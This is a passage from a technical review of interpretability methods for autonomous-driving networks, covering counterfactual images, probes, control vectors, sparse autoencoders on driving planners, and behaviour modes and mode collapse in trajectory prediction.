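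Counterfactual methods for driving search only among realistic images. *STEEX*, by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, uses an image generator that works from a labelled outline of the scene, so it can repaint objects but not move them. *OCTET*, by Zemni and colleagues, can also move objects. Its generator builds a street scene from 40 "blobs", each with a position, size, shape and style, and each usually matching one element of the scene. The method first finds blobs that reproduce the original photograph and keep the driving network's internal response close to the original. It then changes as few blobs as possible to flip the network's decision. In one example, a classifier judged that the car could go left, and moving a yellow car to the left or adding a double line to the road reversed that judgment.

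How often a counterfactual explanation flips the classifier's decision is a weak measure of its quality, since adversarial examples flip it too. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) lists success rates on a forward-or-stop classifier for driving scenes, including 99.5 per cent for STEEX and 81.8 per cent for its own method, TIME, which treats the classifier as a black box. TIME also altered most of each picture, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. Explanations made with an image generator are also limited to changes the generator can draw.

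Zemni and colleagues also tested whether the images help people. Zablocki reports the results for two groups of 20. Participants who had seen counterfactuals correctly predicted the classifier's decision on new images 70 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for those who had not. The classifier had a deliberate flaw that let obstacles on the left influence its judgement of whether the car could turn right. Thirteen people (65 per cent) in the group that saw counterfactuals found the flaw, and nobody in the other group did. The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

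A later method, GIFT, tries to draw a general finding from single cases. It generates many counterfactual images, has one AI model describe the differences in words and another propose which factors drive the decisions. It then checks each proposal by editing fresh images, for example by adding traffic to the left lane. Zablocki gives dense traffic in the left lane an effect of 47 per cent, where 100 per cent would mean that it fully determines the outcome. With these explanations, all participants found the flaw. The checking step matters most here because it discards factors that sound right but don't affect the classifier.

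Predictors that work on tracks and maps can be tested without an image generator, because researchers can edit the scene directly. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues rerouted a bicycle across the target car's path and removed the vehicle ahead of the car. The car then slowed sharply in seven of the ten forecasts and turned right in the other three. When they placed a stopped vehicle in front of a car, the car turned right to avoid it in most forecasts, but left the road in one low-probability forecast. This result is useful to an engineer even without a theory of the network, because it exposes a forecast that the planner should distrust.

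### Removing objects from camera images

Researchers now edit the camera images given to end-to-end driving models, because these models have no list of road users to edit. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) studied Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model that takes images and language and outputs a path for the car. In 210 street scenes from nuScenes, the researchers used an image generator to replace one object at a time with plausible background. For each of about 3,000 edited images, they measured how far the model's average predicted path moved from the original.

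Some results match common sense. Removing a bus shifted the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Red lights had over three times the effect of green ones, though the software could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. Surprisingly, fire hydrants had the second-largest effect after buses, though there were only 17 examples. In one scene, a tennis racket had more influence than anything else.

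The scores for single objects were unstable. With three different random seeds for the model's sampling, only 39.7 per cent of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3 per cent of cases. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model processes the scene as a whole. A figure near half would also be expected if many of the measured shifts were noise. The set-up may have added to the noise, since the model received a single still image, with its other cameras blacked out.

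Redundancy also affects this method. If a person on the crossing and two red lights are each enough to stop the car, removing any one of them changes nothing, so all three appear irrelevant. Shapley values would handle this better because computing them also involves removing objects in groups, but the number of edited images would grow very quickly with the number of objects.

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) avoids part of the noise by looking at coarse driving decisions instead of exact paths. The study masked objects in scenes given to vision-language models, which process images and text together. People changed their decisions only when the masked object was causally relevant, while the models changed theirs about equally often whether it was relevant or not. This comparison averages over many scenes, which makes it more reliable evidence than a ranking of objects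 in any single scene. Like the results of Jost and colleagues, it suggests that current driving models respond to many things that should not matter.

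## Reading the internal features of driving networks

Anyone who can run a network can record its activations, the numbers that its units pass from one layer to the next. If an engineer could find the activations that represent "slow truck ahead", they could check whether the network detected the truck, and could change those numbers to see whether the forecast depends on them. These activations are hard to find because networks rarely have a separate number for each thing that matters on the road.

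### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one unit in a layer. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a direction (a fixed pattern across several neurons).

Suppose a layer with only two neurons has to carry the toy model's three inputs: truck, gap and indicator. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

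$$d_T = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_G = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_S = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of everything present. The first neuron rises for a truck and falls for a gap or an indicator. The second rises for a gap and falls for an indicator. Neither neuron represents a single concept, although each direction does. To detect a truck, one takes the dot product of the activation with $d_T$, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. This gives 1 for a truck alone and −0.5 for a gap alone or an indicator alone.

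This fails when many features occur together. A truck and a gap together give (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for both fall to 0.5. When all three features are present, their directions sum to (0, 0), the same activation as an empty road. Superposition therefore suits features that are absent from most scenes, such as stop signs and ambulances.

### Linear probes

An engineer who has labelled examples can search for a direction with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations trained to predict the label while the network itself stays frozen. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) uses probes on planners that generate candidate paths by removing noise step by step. The probe predicts from the activations at an early step how good each finished path will be, so that the planner can complete only the most promising one. For activations $z_i$ and path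 quality $y_i$ (both measured relative to the scene's average), the weights $w$ solve:

$$\min_w \ \sum_i (w^\top z_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term discourages large weights. An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the later layers use it.

A probe can also succeed because the input already contains the answer. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) corrects for this by training a second probe on the raw inputs and subtracting its score. Its probes predict how surrounding vehicles will move 10 to 40 time steps ahead. In a model trained to imitate recorded driving, the scores tended to fall as the probes predicted further ahead, while a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) largely kept its advantage over the raw inputs.

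### Concept activation vectors and control vectors

Concept activation vectors, introduced by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues in 2018, turn the direction found by a probe into a test of whether the output is sensitive to a concept. The user collects examples of the concept, such as images with a pedestrian crossing, along with random examples, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept vector $v$ points at right angles to the classifier's boundary, towards the concept. The sensitivity of the output $f$ is its rate of change when the activation $h$ moves in that direction:

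$$S = \nabla_h f(h) \cdot v$$

The share of inputs for which $S$ is positive gives a global explanation. The method covers only concepts for which someone has collected examples, and it measures only very small changes.

*Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) applied control vectors to the motion predictors Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. It first sorted recorded movements into classes of speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user, and found that linear probes could read these classes well. RedMotion's probe for speed was right in 94.5 per cent of cases on Waymo data, but this is less impressive than it sounds because past speed is one of the model's inputs.

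They then formed pairs of opposites, such as slow and fast road users, subtracted the activations of one from the other, and extracted the main direction of the differences with principal component analysis. The result is a control vector $V$. While the model runs, they add a multiple of it to the activations:

$$h' = h + \tau V$$

With the speed vector, the predicted speed changed almost in proportion to $\tau$ over a range of plus or minus 50 per cent (correlation 0.988). In one example, raising the speed also changed the predicted route so that it still followed the lanes. This suggests that the later layers processed the altered activation as they would one from a faster car, and adjusted the rest of the prediction to match.

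The vector could also correct a model's predictions in unfamiliar traffic. Taş and Wagner halved the future speeds in the validation data, which raised RedMotion's minADE to 3.27 metres. Adding the speed vector at $\tau = -50$ reduced the error to 1.17 metres, but at $\tau = -70$ it rose again to 1.81 metres, so the correction works only if someone knows roughly how much slower the traffic is.

The angles between the vectors show that a vector's name can be misleading. The vector from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" lay only 10.9 degrees from the speed vector and 6.8 degrees from the acceleration vector. Vehicles are faster than pedestrians, so the examples differed in speed as well as type. Adding the "vehicle" vector therefore mostly makes the model treat the road user as fast.

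### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and control vectors both need a list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without one. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a list $z$ of mostly zero values, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is its direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the features:

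$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The penalty makes most features zero, but it also shrinks the ones that should be active. Many newer SAEs therefore use the top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets all others to zero. This lets the user choose the number of active features directly. An extra loss term usually revives features that have stopped firing.

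Suppose the data in the two-neuron example contain four situations, and the SAE has four features with $k = 1$. Three features point along the truck, gap and indicator directions, and the fourth points along (0.5, 0.87), the activation for truck and gap together. The table gives each feature's value before the top-k rule, which keeps only the highest value in each row.

| Situation | "Truck" | "Gap" | "Indicator" | "Truck and gap" |
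|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck only | 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap only | -0.5 | 1 | -0.5 | 0.5 |
| Indicator only | -0.5 | -0.5 | 1 | -1 |
| Truck and gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | -1 | 1 |

The SAE reconstructs all four activations exactly, so training would not change it. But the "truck" feature is off in the last row, where a truck is present. An engineer who looked at the scenes that activate the feature would see a truck every time and might conclude that it detects trucks. They would then miss the truck in the situation where a cut-in is likely.

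### From activations to a named feature

In Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, the path from raw activations to a tested feature has five steps:

1. Choose a layer. They use the one directly before the model scores its candidate paths, because it summarises the scene and feeds straight into the scores.
2. Record that layer's activations over many scenes and train an SAE on them, with the driving network frozen.
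3. Find the scenes in which a feature is most active, look for what they have in common, and give the feature a provisional name.
4. Measure how the feature affects the outputs. A quick estimate for feature $i$ is the gradient times the feature's distance from its average, $\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}(z_i - \bar z_i)$. For the highest-ranked features, they replace the value with the average and run the rest of the network again.
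5. Suppress or amplify the feature and see how the driving decision changes.

The third step depends heavily on human judgement. In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, an earlier study from 2025, Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues trained an SAE with 49,152 features on a small version of Wayformer. Some features had obvious themes. The scenes that activated feature 6958 most strongly all showed a left turn, and raising its value pushed forecasts towards left turns whatever the scene. Other features were ambiguous, and one seemed to respond to a single recorded scenario, a sign that the SAE had partly memorised its data.

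Three studies from 2026 apply SAEs or similar dictionaries (sets of learned feature directions) to models that choose the car's own path. They use different methods to test the names given to the features.

### Do the features reflect what the network sees?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) presents a compact planner that takes in images from one front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a route intent (an instruction to go left, right or straight on). The model generates 50 five-second paths and selects the one it predicts will be closest to the human driver's. Its average displacement error (ADE) was 1.40 metres, slightly better than that of three comparable planners.

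A sparse autoencoder with 384 features, of which 24 are active at a time, was trained on the planner's last internal layer. Grouping features that tend to fire in the same scenes produced four clusters, with 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. One cluster was most active when the car drove straight slowly or stood still, another when it drove straight fast, and the other two in left and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route intent with 98.3 per cent accuracy, although the clustering had not used the intent labels.

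Overall accuracy was 98.3 per cent, but it varied by route: 99.8 per cent for straight on, 92.9 for left and 86.4 for right. These figures imply that roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the scenes were "straight on", so always giving that answer would have been right 80 to 90 per cent of the time. More importantly, route intent was one of the planner's inputs. Finding it inside the network shows that the SAE separates this information cleanly, but not that the network derived the route from the image. The same applies to speed, which the planner can obtain from the car's past motion.

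Gagvani and colleagues therefore tested whether the features depend on the image at all. They ran 9,000 images through the network with each of the three route intents and with two invented histories, one of a stationary car and one of a car driving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features each input accounted for.

| Source of variation | Share of variance (%) |
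|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1 |
| Past motion | 24.0 |
| Route intent and past motion in combination | 16.9 |
| Image | 14.3 |
| Image in combination with one or both of the others | 18.5 |

About a third of the variation involves the image, so the features do not simply copy the other inputs. The remaining two thirds comes from information given directly to the planner. The analysis also cannot show whether the network would recognise an upcoming turn by itself. Testing this would require a planner trained without the route intent.

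A more specific test used an image generator to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, while the other inputs stayed the same. In one example, a red light strongly changed a small set of features, and the planned path went from driving on to a full stop. Some edits failed. The generator once put a stop sign in an odd place and also deleted parked cars, which makes it hard to tell what caused the features to change.

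*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested names against labels on a larger scale. It studied three driving world models (DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM), which are networks that both predict how a scene will develop and choose the car's actions. The labels were graphs of the vehicles, lanes and traffic lights in 300 camera images from 50 drives, and of the relations between them. Detection software and maps supplied the labels, and people checked only selected graphs.

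The study compared seven kinds of dictionary on three layers of each model. Some were sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and others used blocks of four directions as their basic unit, because a visual concept such as a car can vary in several ways at once. The study's own version also lets each block contribute to neighbouring parts of the image.

Each dictionary received two scores. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. Semantic agreement averages eleven tasks, such as marking where the cars are with a single unit, or telling from the whole reconstruction whether one car is ahead of another. A selection of the results for dictionaries trained on the full data:

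| Dictionary | Reconstruction | Semantic agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.680 | 0.540 |
| Nested (Matryoshka) SAE | 0.668 | 0.567 |
| Grassmannian blocks | 0.744 | 0.587 |
| Tao and colleagues' spatial blocks | 0.755 | 0.589 |

The nested SAE reconstructs the activations slightly less well than the standard one but matches the labels better. Researchers often choose an SAE by reconstruction error alone, so they can end up with the less readable one. The gap between the last two rows is too small to mean much, since the validation set had only 66 images.

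Single units detected most targets poorly. In a version trained on 800 scenes, the best unit for each target reached an F1 score (1 is perfect) of 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars, 0.23 for trucks and buses, and 0.05 for traffic lights. The scores are low partly because these models divide the image into a coarse grid, and a distant traffic light is much smaller than a cell. Only ten validation images contained a usable light. Even so, the traffic-light unit is too unreliable for checking whether the model has detected a red light.

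### Which features affect the decision

A feature can be active without supporting the chosen path. Motzkus and Bernhard describe a scene in which a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but lowered the score of the selected path, which went straight on. The feature's activity showed that the model had detected the possible turn, but only its effect on the score showed how the model used that information.

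The study examined two planners that score many candidate paths, GTRS and iPAD. GTRS has a separate output, or scoring head, for each part of the driving score, including progress, collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. This lets engineers trace a feature to a particular part of the decision. iPAD focuses on a single overall score, so engineers learn less from the same analysis.

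A group of GTRS features responded to a car ahead. As they should in a planner, these features affected every scoring head, and they influenced the collision heads much more strongly for candidate paths that would have hit the car.

One of these features, number 58, also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the network learned a shortcut, since a car close ahead often means a queue at a junction. The shortcut would usually give the right answer, but it could fail when the lane ahead is empty at a red light, or when traffic queues where there is no light.

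To confirm the shortcut, one would have to change the car ahead while keeping the traffic light the same. The heads also make the results harder to interpret, because a high traffic-light score means that the model detects no violation, and the score is highest when the scene has no traffic light.

Motzkus and Bernhard also found that iPAD's planner had apparently learned to ignore the rear camera, perhaps because the training data never rewarded using the rear view. When they removed the camera's image, the features did not change, and they could measure no gradient from the output back to the camera. Ignoring the rear camera matters for safety, for example when a fast car approaches from behind before a lane change. They didn't need to name any features to find the problem, and deleting the image and comparing the planned paths would probably have revealed it too.

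### Correcting a planner through its features

If the features capture something useful, they should help improve the planner. Gagvani and colleagues trained a small add-on network, an adapter, that takes the SAE features as input and corrects the scores of the 50 proposed paths. The adapter reduced the error of the selected path by 3.44 per cent, or about 5 centimetres. On average, the selected path moved from rank 16.7 to 15.6 out of 50.

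Most of this gain did not depend on the SAE. The same adapter reduced the error by 2.74 per cent when it was given the raw activations, and by 2.86 per cent with an encoder of the same size trained from random weights on this task alone. The SAE therefore contributed about 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points, or roughly a centimetre.

Motzkus and Bernhard changed the planner's behaviour without retraining it. They suppressed three of the SAE's 256 features in GTRS: feature 177, which had a negative influence on several scoring heads, and features 59 and 71, which correlate with it. They measured the effect with NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests planned paths against recorded traffic.

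| Measure (higher is better) | With SAE | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Stays on drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner, without an SAE, scored 0.524. Inserting the SAE therefore lowered the score somewhat, because its reconstruction is imperfect, but the suppression more than made up for the loss. However, progress fell by about a sixth. The modified planner tends to choose more moderate paths that stay in the lane, and a car that travels less far has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something.

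It is less clear that the gain came from removing a specific fault. Top-k SAEs of other sizes scored between 0.418 and 0.552 with nothing suppressed, so passing the activations through a different SAE can shift the score by more than the 0.096 gained here. Motzkus and Bernhard compare their result with the unmodified planner, but not with suppressing three features chosen at random. They chose features 177, 59 and 71 for their effects and do not explain what they represent, so the result is closer to tuning the planner than to understanding it.

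### What interventions prove that correlations do not

A feature that is active whenever the car brakes may cause the braking or merely accompany it. Gagvani and colleagues calculated how each of 270 features correlates with the planned path in ordinary scenes, then amplified the feature and measured how the path changed. For braking, the correlation and the measured effect agreed in direction for 56.7 per cent of features, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. For the curvature of the path, they agreed for only 40.3 per cent, so an engineer who inferred a feature's effect from its correlation would have been wrong more often than right.

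Single features could still be reliable controls. Amplifying feature 137, for example, increased braking in every scene tested. But the features that reacted to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian in the edited images were only loosely related to those that made the planner brake, with the direction matching in 61 per cent of cases and a correlation of 0.172. The abstract calls the effects of steering predictable, which is true of the best features but not of most.

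Interventions thus show whether the later layers respond to a direction, but not what the direction means. In the two-neuron example, subtracting the indicator direction from the activation of an empty road gives (0.5, 0.87). A truck and a gap together produce the same activation, so the network would now forecast a cut-in. Someone who had named the direction correctly would still draw the absurd conclusion that cars cut in because they are not signalling.

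Large edits make such accidents more likely. Tao and colleagues searched for edits to a world model's internal features that would prevent collisions in simulated scenes where the model's planned path led to one. Their main text presents two scenes with SimWAM. In one, adding a direction within a car-related block made the car approach a box truck more slowly. In the other, removing a road-related block changed the path around a delivery truck and delayed the car. With each edit, the car avoided the collision and passed all other driving checks in three runs with different random noise.

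Measured by vector length, the first edit was 10.3 times as large as the original activation, and the second was 2.5 times as large. Activations of that size may never occur in normal driving. The researchers had also chosen the direction of the first edit because it slowed the car in another scene. The edit slowed the car here too, which shows that the effect carries over to a second scene but hardly shows that the model had overlooked the truck before the edit.

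Comparisons with random edits are more informative. None of three random directions within the same car-related block prevented the first collision, so a large disturbance to the block was not enough. In the second scene, one of three random rotations of the road-related block's contribution prevented contact, which weakens the case that the block's specific content mattered.

The supplement extends the search to 16 collision cases, eight from SimWAM and eight from a version of DriveLaW. Edits consistently prevented the collision in 11 of them, and in six the car also passed every other driving check in all three runs. This is better evidence than two scenes, but the researchers searched for a separate edit for each case and tested it on the same scene. An engineer would need an edit that works in new scenes and does no harm in the thousands that the planner already handled correctly. The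 other vehicles in the simulation also followed their recorded paths regardless of what the car did, and Gagvani and colleagues likewise tested only in open loop.

### What stays unnamed

Most features in these dictionaries have no name. Of the 49,152 features in the Wayformer SAE, 26,999 were ever active, and the study discusses only a handful. Gagvani and colleagues' four clusters cover 161 of 384 features. The features that most reliably control the path's curvature and sideways position are outside these clusters, so engineers know how these features change the path but not what in the scene activates them.

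The names given to features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Motzkus and Bernhard checked how well single features matched the car's speed, acceleration and driving command. The average best correlation was 0.85 in an SAE with 256 features but 0.76 in one with 1,024, because the larger SAE spread the same information over several features. Someone looking for "the speed feature" would find it in one dictionary but only fragments of it in another, even though the driving network was the same.

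Even the best of Tao and colleagues' dictionaries leaves about a quarter of the variation in the activation unexplained. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction would delete this remainder, so they add only the change in a block to the original activation. The planner can therefore still use the remainder. If no feature for pedestrians turns up, the network may not represent pedestrians, or it may represent them in the remainder or across many features with other names. Designers can avoid this search by fixing the concepts before training and building them into the decision path, but the network must then use the concepts they chose.

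## How prediction networks produce behaviour modes

Behaviour modes such as "keep lane" and "cut in" are the obvious concepts to build into a prediction model. Designers first adopted them for accuracy, because a single path cannot represent two different futures, but they also make a forecast easier to read.

### Why one forecast is not enough

Suppose the car in the next lane is behind a slow truck and has its indicator on, but our lane has no gap (T = 1, G = 0, S = 1). In the toy model f is −1, so the car cuts in with a probability of 0.27. It moves 3.5 metres sideways if it cuts in and 0 metres if it keeps its lane.

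A network that outputs only one path and is trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average, 0.269 × 3.5 = 0.94 metres. That would put the side of a 1.8-metre-wide car just over the lane marking, where neither behaviour puts it. If the network is trained to minimise absolute error instead, it learns to predict the median, 0 metres, and the forecast omits the cut-in.

*Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles with Maneuver based LSTMs* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) gives the example of a driver closing in on a slower car. The driver will either brake or change lanes and overtake. The average of the two is to stay in lane without slowing down, which the driver will not do.

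The planner needs both modes and their probabilities. If easing off carries a penalty of 1 and an unforeseen cut-in a penalty of 20 (both numbers are invented), then at a cut-in probability of 0.27, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.27 × 20 = 5.4. Easing off is therefore better, as it is whenever the probability of a cut-in is above 1/20, or 0.05. A planner that receives only the most likely mode, "keep lane", has no basis for easing off.

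Deo and Trivedi therefore split the forecast into modes. If $X$ is the scene, $Y$ the trajectory and $m$ the mode, then:

$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_m p(m \mid X)\; p(Y \mid m, X)$$

The first factor is the probability that the driver does $m$, and the second describes how the car would move in that case. In the example, the sum weights a path that stays in lane by 0.73 and a path that cuts in by 0.27.

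This equation is a general rule of probability, so it would also hold if $m$ were the colour of the car. The modes explain a forecast only if a person can say what each one stands for and the forecast path changes with the mode. Networks obtain their modes in four main ways, which differ on both points.

### Labelled manoeuvres

Deo and Trivedi divide motorway driving into six manoeuvres: keeping the lane, changing left or changing right, each with or without braking. They label the recordings using fixed rules. A car counts as changing lanes from four seconds before it crosses the line until four seconds after. It counts as braking if its average speed over the next five seconds is below 0.8 times its current speed.

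The model uses LSTMs, networks that read a sequence step by step. Its input is the last three seconds of movement of the car and six neighbours. One part outputs the probability of each manoeuvre. A second part takes a manoeuvre as an extra input and outputs an expected position and a spread for each moment of the next five seconds. The two parts train separately, and during training the second part always receives the true manoeuvre. In use, the second part computes a forecast for each of the six manoeuvres, and the formula combines them.

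A person can name these modes, and overwriting the manoeuvre changes the predicted path. Accuracy tests also suggest that the path depends on the manoeuvre. When the model used the most likely manoeuvre, its error five seconds ahead was 4.66 metres, compared with 6.68 metres when assuming constant velocity. The error fell considerably further when the researchers supplied the true manoeuvre.

The model loses part of this benefit because it multiplies the probability of the lane manoeuvre by the probability of braking, as if they were independent. Suppose the driver closing in on a slower car brakes or changes lanes with equal probability, but never does both. The model then gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to keeping the lane without braking, which is the impossible average again.

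### Goal points on the map

Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018) objected in *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* that a list of manoeuvres may be hard to write for complex city driving, even if one works on a motorway. Goal-based models take their modes from the map instead. Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2023), in *Towards trustworthy multi-modal motion prediction*, review several, including TNT, which places candidate endpoints around the centre lines of nearby lanes.

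The network scores every candidate, and training treats the one nearest to the car's true endpoint as the correct answer. It also produces a path to each promising candidate. Many of these paths are nearly the same, so a final step called non-maximum suppression keeps the path with the highest score, deletes those close to it and repeats this with the rest. DenseTNT, a successor, does not use hand-placed candidates.

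In the formula, $m$ is now a point on the map. A person can name it by its lane, for example "ends in our lane, 40 metres ahead", and the path depends on $m$ because it has to lead there. But an endpoint doesn't fully describe a behaviour. A car that yields at a junction and one that goes first can both end up in the same lane, and their endpoints differ only in how far along the lane they are.

### Fixed anchor trajectories

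Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019), in *MultiPath*, start from a fixed set of typical trajectories, called anchors. They obtain the anchors by sorting recorded trajectories into clusters of similar shape (with the k-means algorithm) and averaging each cluster. For every anchor $a^k$, the network outputs a probability $\pi_k$, a correction $\mu_t^k$ for each time step, and a spread $\Sigma_t^k$. The correction fits the anchor to the scene, for example to the curve of the road. If $\hat k$ is the anchor closest to the true trajectory $y$, the training loss for one example is:

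$$-\log \pi_{\hat k} \;-\; \sum_t \log \mathcal{N}\big(y_t \,\big|\, a_t^{\hat k} + \mu_t^{\hat k},\ \Sigma_t^{\hat k}\big)$$

$\mathcal{N}$ is the normal distribution. The first term raises the probability of the correct anchor, and the second improves the corrected path and spread for that anchor only.

Anchors have no names, and Chai and colleagues say only that they might correspond to concepts such as "change lanes" or "slow down". A person can usually name an anchor by looking at its shape. The predicted path is the anchor plus a correction. Nothing limits the size of the correction, so a network could bend a "straight on" anchor into a turn. Training discourages this because the network learns each anchor's corrections only from the trajectories closest to that anchor.

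A single anchor's probability can understate how likely a behaviour is, because several anchors can represent the same behaviour. If five anchors all mean "straight on" and each has a probability of 0.14, while a single left-turn anchor has 0.30, the most likely anchor is the left turn, although the total probability of going straight is 0.70. Most recorded cars drive in a few common ways, and on some data sets the clustering produced many near-duplicate anchors, so the researchers spaced the anchors evenly instead.

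### Modes without labels

The network can also find its own modes. The model by Cui and colleagues outputs a fixed number of paths, each with a probability, and nobody says what the paths should represent. In training, only the path closest to the truth counts:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \ \mathrm{dist}(Y, \hat Y_m), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p_{m^*} + \alpha\, L(Y, \hat Y_{m^*})$$

$\hat Y_m$ is the $m$-th path, $p_m$ its probability, $L$ the distance from the true path $Y$, and $\alpha$ a weight. Training with this method, called winner-takes-all, moves only the winning path closer to $Y$ and raises its probability. A path that happens to be good at right turns wins in scenes with right turns and becomes better at them, so the paths specialise.

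The behaviour each predicted path specialises in depends partly on the number of paths and the rule for choosing the winning path. With four paths, "straight on" split into a fast and a slow version. In another example, the right-turn path was closest to the true path by distance, although the car went straight. Cui and colleagues therefore compare the direction of the endpoints first and use distance only to break ties. People can name such modes only after looking at many outputs, and path 2 may not mean the same thing in every scene or after retraining.

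Variational autoencoders replace the numbered paths with a few random numbers, $z$, which the network turns into a trajectory. The sum in the formula becomes an average over all values of $z$, and these values have no names. In *Multi-modal Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Behavior via an Interpretable Model*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2019) added a named input to such a network, the exit that a car will take from an eight-branch roundabout. They estimate the probability of each exit by comparing the car's past track with a reference path to that exit, and a person can check this comparison.

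In the scene presented, the network without the exit input produced a single pattern of movement from ten random draws and missed one possible exit. With the same draws, the network with the exit input produced forecasts that covered the different exits. One selected scene is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because the exit input directly specifies which behaviour to produce.

### From manoeuvres to learned queries

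Since 2018, leading models have mostly moved towards unnamed modes. Many now use learned queries, which are lists of numbers adjusted during training. The network uses each query to collect the information relevant to one possible future. MTR, for example, outputs 64 weighted possibilities, from which non-maximum suppression selects six. *ModeSeq* (2024) generates its modes one after another, so that later ones can differ from earlier ones. *TrajFlow* (2025) generates several trajectories with confidence scores in a single pass.

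The best predictor may not even need modes that correspond to whole behaviours. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, trained a model called DONUT in two ways that both maximise the probability it gives to the true path. In one version, each mode keeps the same weight for all eight seconds, so it describes a complete trajectory. In the other, the weights can change at every time step:

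$$-\log p(Y) = -\sum_t \log \sum_k \pi_{k,t}\; p_{k,t}(y_t)$$

The second version was slightly more accurate on Waymo data, with a minFDE of 1.02 metres against 1.04. But a mode with a weight of 0.6 after two seconds and 0.1 after six isn't a behaviour that a car could carry out. An engineer who wants to know whether a neighbouring car will cut in has to add up the probability of all positions in our lane, because the network doesn't label the behaviour.

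Named modes are still in use. *CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines learned queries with three named kinds of interaction between two cars: yielding, neutral and aggressive. Its planner starts with one path that is safe for the next few moments, then branches according to the mode, so an error in the mode can change how the car drives.

### Mode collapse

A predictor suffers from mode collapse if it fails to output some of the behaviours that are really possible. The training loss can cause this directly. Before winner-takes-all, the obvious choice was to weight the error of every path by its probability:

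$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m p_m\, L(Y, \hat Y_m)$$

With this loss, each path has to do well in every scene. In the example with a 27 per cent chance of a cut-in, the best position for any single path is the median, 0 metres, so all the paths end up there. Cui and colleagues found that a model with one path had an error of 4.14 metres six seconds ahead, while models with two, three and four paths trained on this loss had errors of 4.17, 4.13 and 4.13 metres. Training three paths with winner-takes-all reduced the error to about 2.3 metres. *Shifts* (2021) points out that a benchmark measure of the same form has the same defect, because a collapsed model gets the best score.

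Winner-takes-all can also collapse if one path starts out closest to most of the true trajectories, because that path wins nearly every time and the others never learn. Chai and colleagues tested winner-takes-all on an artificial junction where cars go left, straight on or right with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. In five trials with four learning rates, the model used only one or two of its five paths. MultiPath with three fixed anchors recovered all three directions and their probabilities.

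These tests cover the routes one car can take, but the order in which two cars go is often more important for safety. *Mode Collapse Happens*, a study from Delft University of Technology by Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), examined this order in nuScenes. The researchers looked for pairs of vehicles that start on different paths and later reach the same stretch of road within six seconds of each other. Only 351 of 16,756 pairs qualified, and 41 of these were in the test set.

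To tell who goes first, they follow the direction from one car to the other, $\theta_t$, and add up its changes:

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_t (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

At a crossing, this direction turns clockwise if one car goes first and counterclockwise if the other does. The researchers simulate both orders by making one car accelerate and the other brake, within comfortable limits. An order is feasible if the cars do not collide. They count a collapse whenever a feasible order is missing from all the model's forecasts, and they stop once only one order is feasible.

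| Model (six-second forecasts) | Most likely forecast has the right order (%) | Some forecast has the right order (%) | A feasible order is missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, five joint forecasts | 74.0 | 89.3 | 69.8 |
| Constant velocity, one forecast | 80.6 | 80.6 | 100.0 |
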